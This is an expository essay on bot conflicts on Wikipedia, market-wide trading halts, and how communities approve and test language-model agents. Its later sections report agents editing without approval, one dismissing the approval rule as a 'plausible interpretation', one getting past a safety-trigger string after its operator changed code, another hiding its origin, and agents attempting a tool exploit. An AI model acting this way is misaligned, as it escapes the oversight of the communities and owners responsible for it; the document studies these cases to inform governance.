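Tsvetkova and colleagues thought bots probably disagreed because their owners worked from the bottom up, with no formal way to coordinate. Geiger and Halfaker reply that Wikipedia governs bots in the same way as articles, through decentralised discussion supported by written policies. Dozens of language editions have their own approval process, and a stricter global process covers editions too small to have one. They also point out that researchers had studied this system for almost a decade without reporting conflict on the scale that Tsvetkova and colleagues claimed.

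The two sides are partly talking about different things. The approval process connects each owner with the community, but the policy does not require anyone to compare a new task with all the tasks already approved. An experienced reviewer may remember a similar bot, which is useful, but that check is informal, so the first study was right on this point.

But the missing step seems to have done little harm. Geiger and Halfaker estimated that no more than 4% of reverts between bots on articles were genuine conflict, and people eventually resolved every conflict the two researchers examined. The fact that earlier researchers didn't report such conflicts is weaker evidence, since they could easily have missed the same slow conflicts that editors missed. Wikipedia can also tolerate such mistakes because it keeps old versions of its pages. The same informal arrangement might be far too weak for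 trading programs, because nobody can reverse their losses so easily.

Reverts between bots became less common after the clean-up of 2013, mainly because of Wikidata. Bots no longer had to maintain the lists that had led to about half of the reverts on English articles and 79 to 96% of those in the other six editions. The approval system can't explain most of the decline, because its committee had existed since 2004 and reverts kept increasing through the rest of that decade.

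Approval helped the change go smoothly. Addbot's owner obtained permission from many editions, so other owners knew why their bots' links were disappearing. Approval may also have reduced conflict in other ways, which Geiger and Halfaker suggest as a reason that reverts came after longer delays in later years. But the end of link maintenance changed the mix of jobs, which could have lengthened the typical delay by itself. A fairer test would compare conflicts per million edits before and after an edition tightened its rules, counting only jobs that Wikidata did not affect.

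### Stopping a market without knowing the cause

A *market-wide trading halt* stops all trading in shares once prices have fallen by a set amount, whoever is selling and for whatever reason. Unlike an administrator blocking a bot, it doesn't require anyone to know which program to stop, which is useful in a market where nobody can read the other traders' programs.

American exchanges adopted such halts after the crash of October 1987. They were not triggered during the flash crash, because the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow and the index was down only about 9% at its lowest. The exchanges then lowered the thresholds and based them on the S&P 500. The current system took effect in 2013.

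| Fall from the previous day's close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

At its lowest point in the flash crash, the S&P 500 was more than 8% below its previous close, so the current rule would have stopped trading shortly before prices recovered anyway. People would probably have credited the halt with the recovery. Halts follow extreme falls, so a rebound after a halt doesn't show that the halt caused it.

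The halts of March 2020, early in the pandemic, are no more conclusive. Each came when the index was down 7%.

| Day | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|
| 9 March | −7.6% |
| 12 March | −9.5% |
| 16 March | −12.0% |
| 18 March | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index ended lower than the level at which trading was halted, though nobody knows how far it would have fallen without a halt. The news was also bad enough to justify large falls. A halt can interrupt selling that feeds on itself and give people time to tell it apart from selling driven by the news, but it can't remove a real reason to sell.

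A halt can also create a feedback loop. Traders who expect the market to close may hurry to sell before it does, which pushes prices closer to the threshold and makes others hurry too. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In January 2016, China introduced a system that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the market reached the second threshold within minutes of reopening. The same thing happened on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour, and the authorities suspended the system that night. Two days are little evidence of a magnet effect, but the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six between the first two in the American system.

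Halting only part of a market can cause different problems. American exchanges also pause trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds, which should prevent anything like Accenture's one-cent trades. On 24 August 2015 this rule triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in fewer than 500 shares and funds. Many of the pauses were in funds that hold shares. With so many prices missing or unreliable, arbitrageurs struggled to value the funds, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

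Wikipedia could use the same idea against slow conflicts by counting reverts instead of tracking a price. Its rule for people forbids more than three reverts on a page within 24 hours, which would not catch a bot that returns monthly. A rule without a time limit could alert both owners whenever two bots undo each other three times on one page. In Geiger and Halfaker's data, exchanges of at least three reverts made up about 1.5% of the reverts on articles. That is some 8,400 over 16 years, or about ten a week across seven editions, few enough for people to check. The rule would still miss bots that clash only once on each of many pages.

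### Language-model agents on Wikipedia

The English Wikipedia has tightened its rules on language models several times since 2025. In August 2025, editors let administrators quickly delete certain machine-written articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the signs justifying deletion include invented references and remarks addressed to the model's user. Any reasonable person reviewing the text would have removed them. Under a November guideline quoted by Willison (2025), editors should not use language models to generate new articles from scratch.

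The wider ban of 20 March 2026 covers generating or rewriting any article content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content. By August, editors had extended quick deletion to all "unambiguously LLM-generated pages". *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) notes that the discussion left it somewhat unclear how this applies to templates and other code.

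These rules cover text, but an agent that edits on its own also needs approval as a bot. The best-documented agent that lacked this approval is TomWikiAssist, which began editing in the first week of March 2026 and created several articles. It used Anthropic's Claude and OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act without supervision. Gizmodo reports that, according to the agent's blog, its owner had told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles and nobody approved its changes.

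On 6 March, volunteers who check new articles recognised the style of a language model. When they asked about it, the agent replied that it had not applied for bot approval and called this a plausible interpretation of the rules, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles*. An administrator blocked the account for running without approval.

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes another attempt to stop the agent. Just before the block, an editor posted a string of characters meant to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped replying. About a week later, it answered a question on its talk page, where blocked accounts can usually still write. Another editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. The agent posted a complaint about that editor's conduct and then lost access to its talk page too. The same editor searched the project's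 public code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts.

The block worked because it applied to the account, regardless of the program behind it, while the string of characters worked only as long as the operator allowed it to. Speed limits didn't matter because the agent edited at a human pace. Editors have argued over whether the rule on "bot-like editing" already covers such agents. That rule lets them treat fast, careless editing the same way whether or not a program made the edits, but an unapproved agent can edit slowly and carefully.

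Editors also found it harder than usual to identify a responsible owner. The agent posted a name unprompted, but editors could not be sure it was correct, and Wikipedia has strict rules against revealing a user's identity. A second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, ignored warnings and used internet connections that disguised its origin before editors blocked it in March. Both accounts were fairly easy to recognise, so they are a poor guide to how many agents edit unnoticed.

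Approval also depends on owners knowing that their bots will edit. *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026) describes the Wikimedia Foundation's report, on 5 October 2026, of unauthorised activity by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the foundation's statement that almost all the edits were tests and that none were on pages general readers see. The agents also tried unsuccessfully to exploit a note-taking tool, and their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. If nobody at OpenAI intended these edits, the company would not have thought to request approval for them.

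### Approving an agent that chooses its own steps

Approving a bot for a defined task works well when the bot is simple, because the task describes its edits as well as its purpose. A bot assigned to "point redirects at the article's current title" has almost nothing to decide. A task like "improve articles about AI safety" states a purpose but permits millions of different edits, which reviewers can't judge in advance.

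A trial is also less informative about an agent than about a simple bot. If one edit in 1,000 is harmful, a trial of 50 edits has about a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones, but at 20 edits a minute the bot would later make one every 50 minutes on average. A reviewer can make up for this by reading a simple bot's code, but reading an agent's instructions helps much less because they don't determine what it will write. The agent's behaviour can also change when its owner switches to a new model, even if the task stays the same.

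One solution is to approve agents based on what they can do instead of what their owners have told them to do. *Monthly General Meeting, May 2026* (2026), from the internet chat network Libera.Chat, contains a draft rule that staff should assume a language-model bot may take any action its software permits, regardless of its prompt. If the software can join new chat rooms, staff would disregard an instruction to stay in one room. In *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026), the network reaffirmed that it should ban agent software that can "wander", but postponed possible policy changes until January 2027.

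On Wikipedia, this principle would mean that an ordinary program checks every edit the model proposes and saves it only if, for example, the page is a redirect and the edit changes only its target. Reviewers could then approve this small program in the usual way. The agent would lose much of the flexibility that made it attractive and could still choose wrong targets, but it could not write articles or file complaints.

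Another option is to leave the final decision to people. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, rejects direct editing by AI but thinks agents could alert editors to news they would otherwise miss, according to AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. The policy already treats tools that leave each decision to a person differently from bots. Requiring human decisions also limits agents to the rate at which volunteers can check their suggestions. Approval by defined task seems a poor fit for agents that write freely and save their own edits, and the policy's general ban on unsupervised edits that depend on context already excludes most of what they would do.

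### Testing bots together

Most tests of a single bot use recorded or prepared inputs, which can't react to it. If bordeebook's owner had tested its pricing program against a list of profnath's past prices, the program would have set each price 27% above profnath's, and nothing would have gone wrong, because the recorded prices couldn't rise in response. Tests of trading programs have the same limitation. European Union rules have required firms to test their algorithms before use since 2018, but other firms' programs may behave differently in a test than in a real panic.

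Testing simple bots together could take little effort. Someone could copy a sample of pages and let all the bots edit the copies repeatedly, without human edits. Bots with compatible rules should eventually leave the pages alone. If a page keeps returning to an earlier version, at least two rules are incompatible. On a copy of one of the mathematics lists, FrescoBot would shorten a link and Mathbot would restore it. The test would reveal this conflict after two edits, whereas people took two and a half years to find it. Xqbot and Darknessbot would pass because their rules were compatible.

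Running all the bots at once would also reveal loops of three or more bots without anyone listing the possible groups. But the test would find only conflicts that the sampled pages trigger. It could miss Cyberbot II's bug if the sample contained no page with the right kind of reference, and it would not show the conflict between RussBot and Cydebot unless someone had left an outdated redirect in the sample.

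Conversational agents need more elaborate tests because they act partly at random and respond to one another's past behavior. Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of test games released in 2021, places trained agents in groups with unfamiliar partners and measures how well they do. In the simulated towns and the two-week trial of agents with email accounts, the agents could also talk freely and use many tools. These experiments are good for uncovering kinds of failure nobody had thought to look for, but too few runs have been published to show how common each failure is.

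The naming-game experiments, which measured how many stubborn agents it took to overturn a group's choice, are narrower but better controlled. A company could test its own agents in the same way, replacing the stubborn agents with a few faulty or hostile ones. It would also have to vary the group's size and mix of models.

A joint test can include only the bots that the testers have. A company can run a thousand copies of its own agent, but it usually can't obtain its competitors' trading programs or the private instructions of agents on a public message board. Wikipedia encourages bot owners to publish their code but doesn't generally require it, so anyone testing all its bots together would have to ask some owners for copies.
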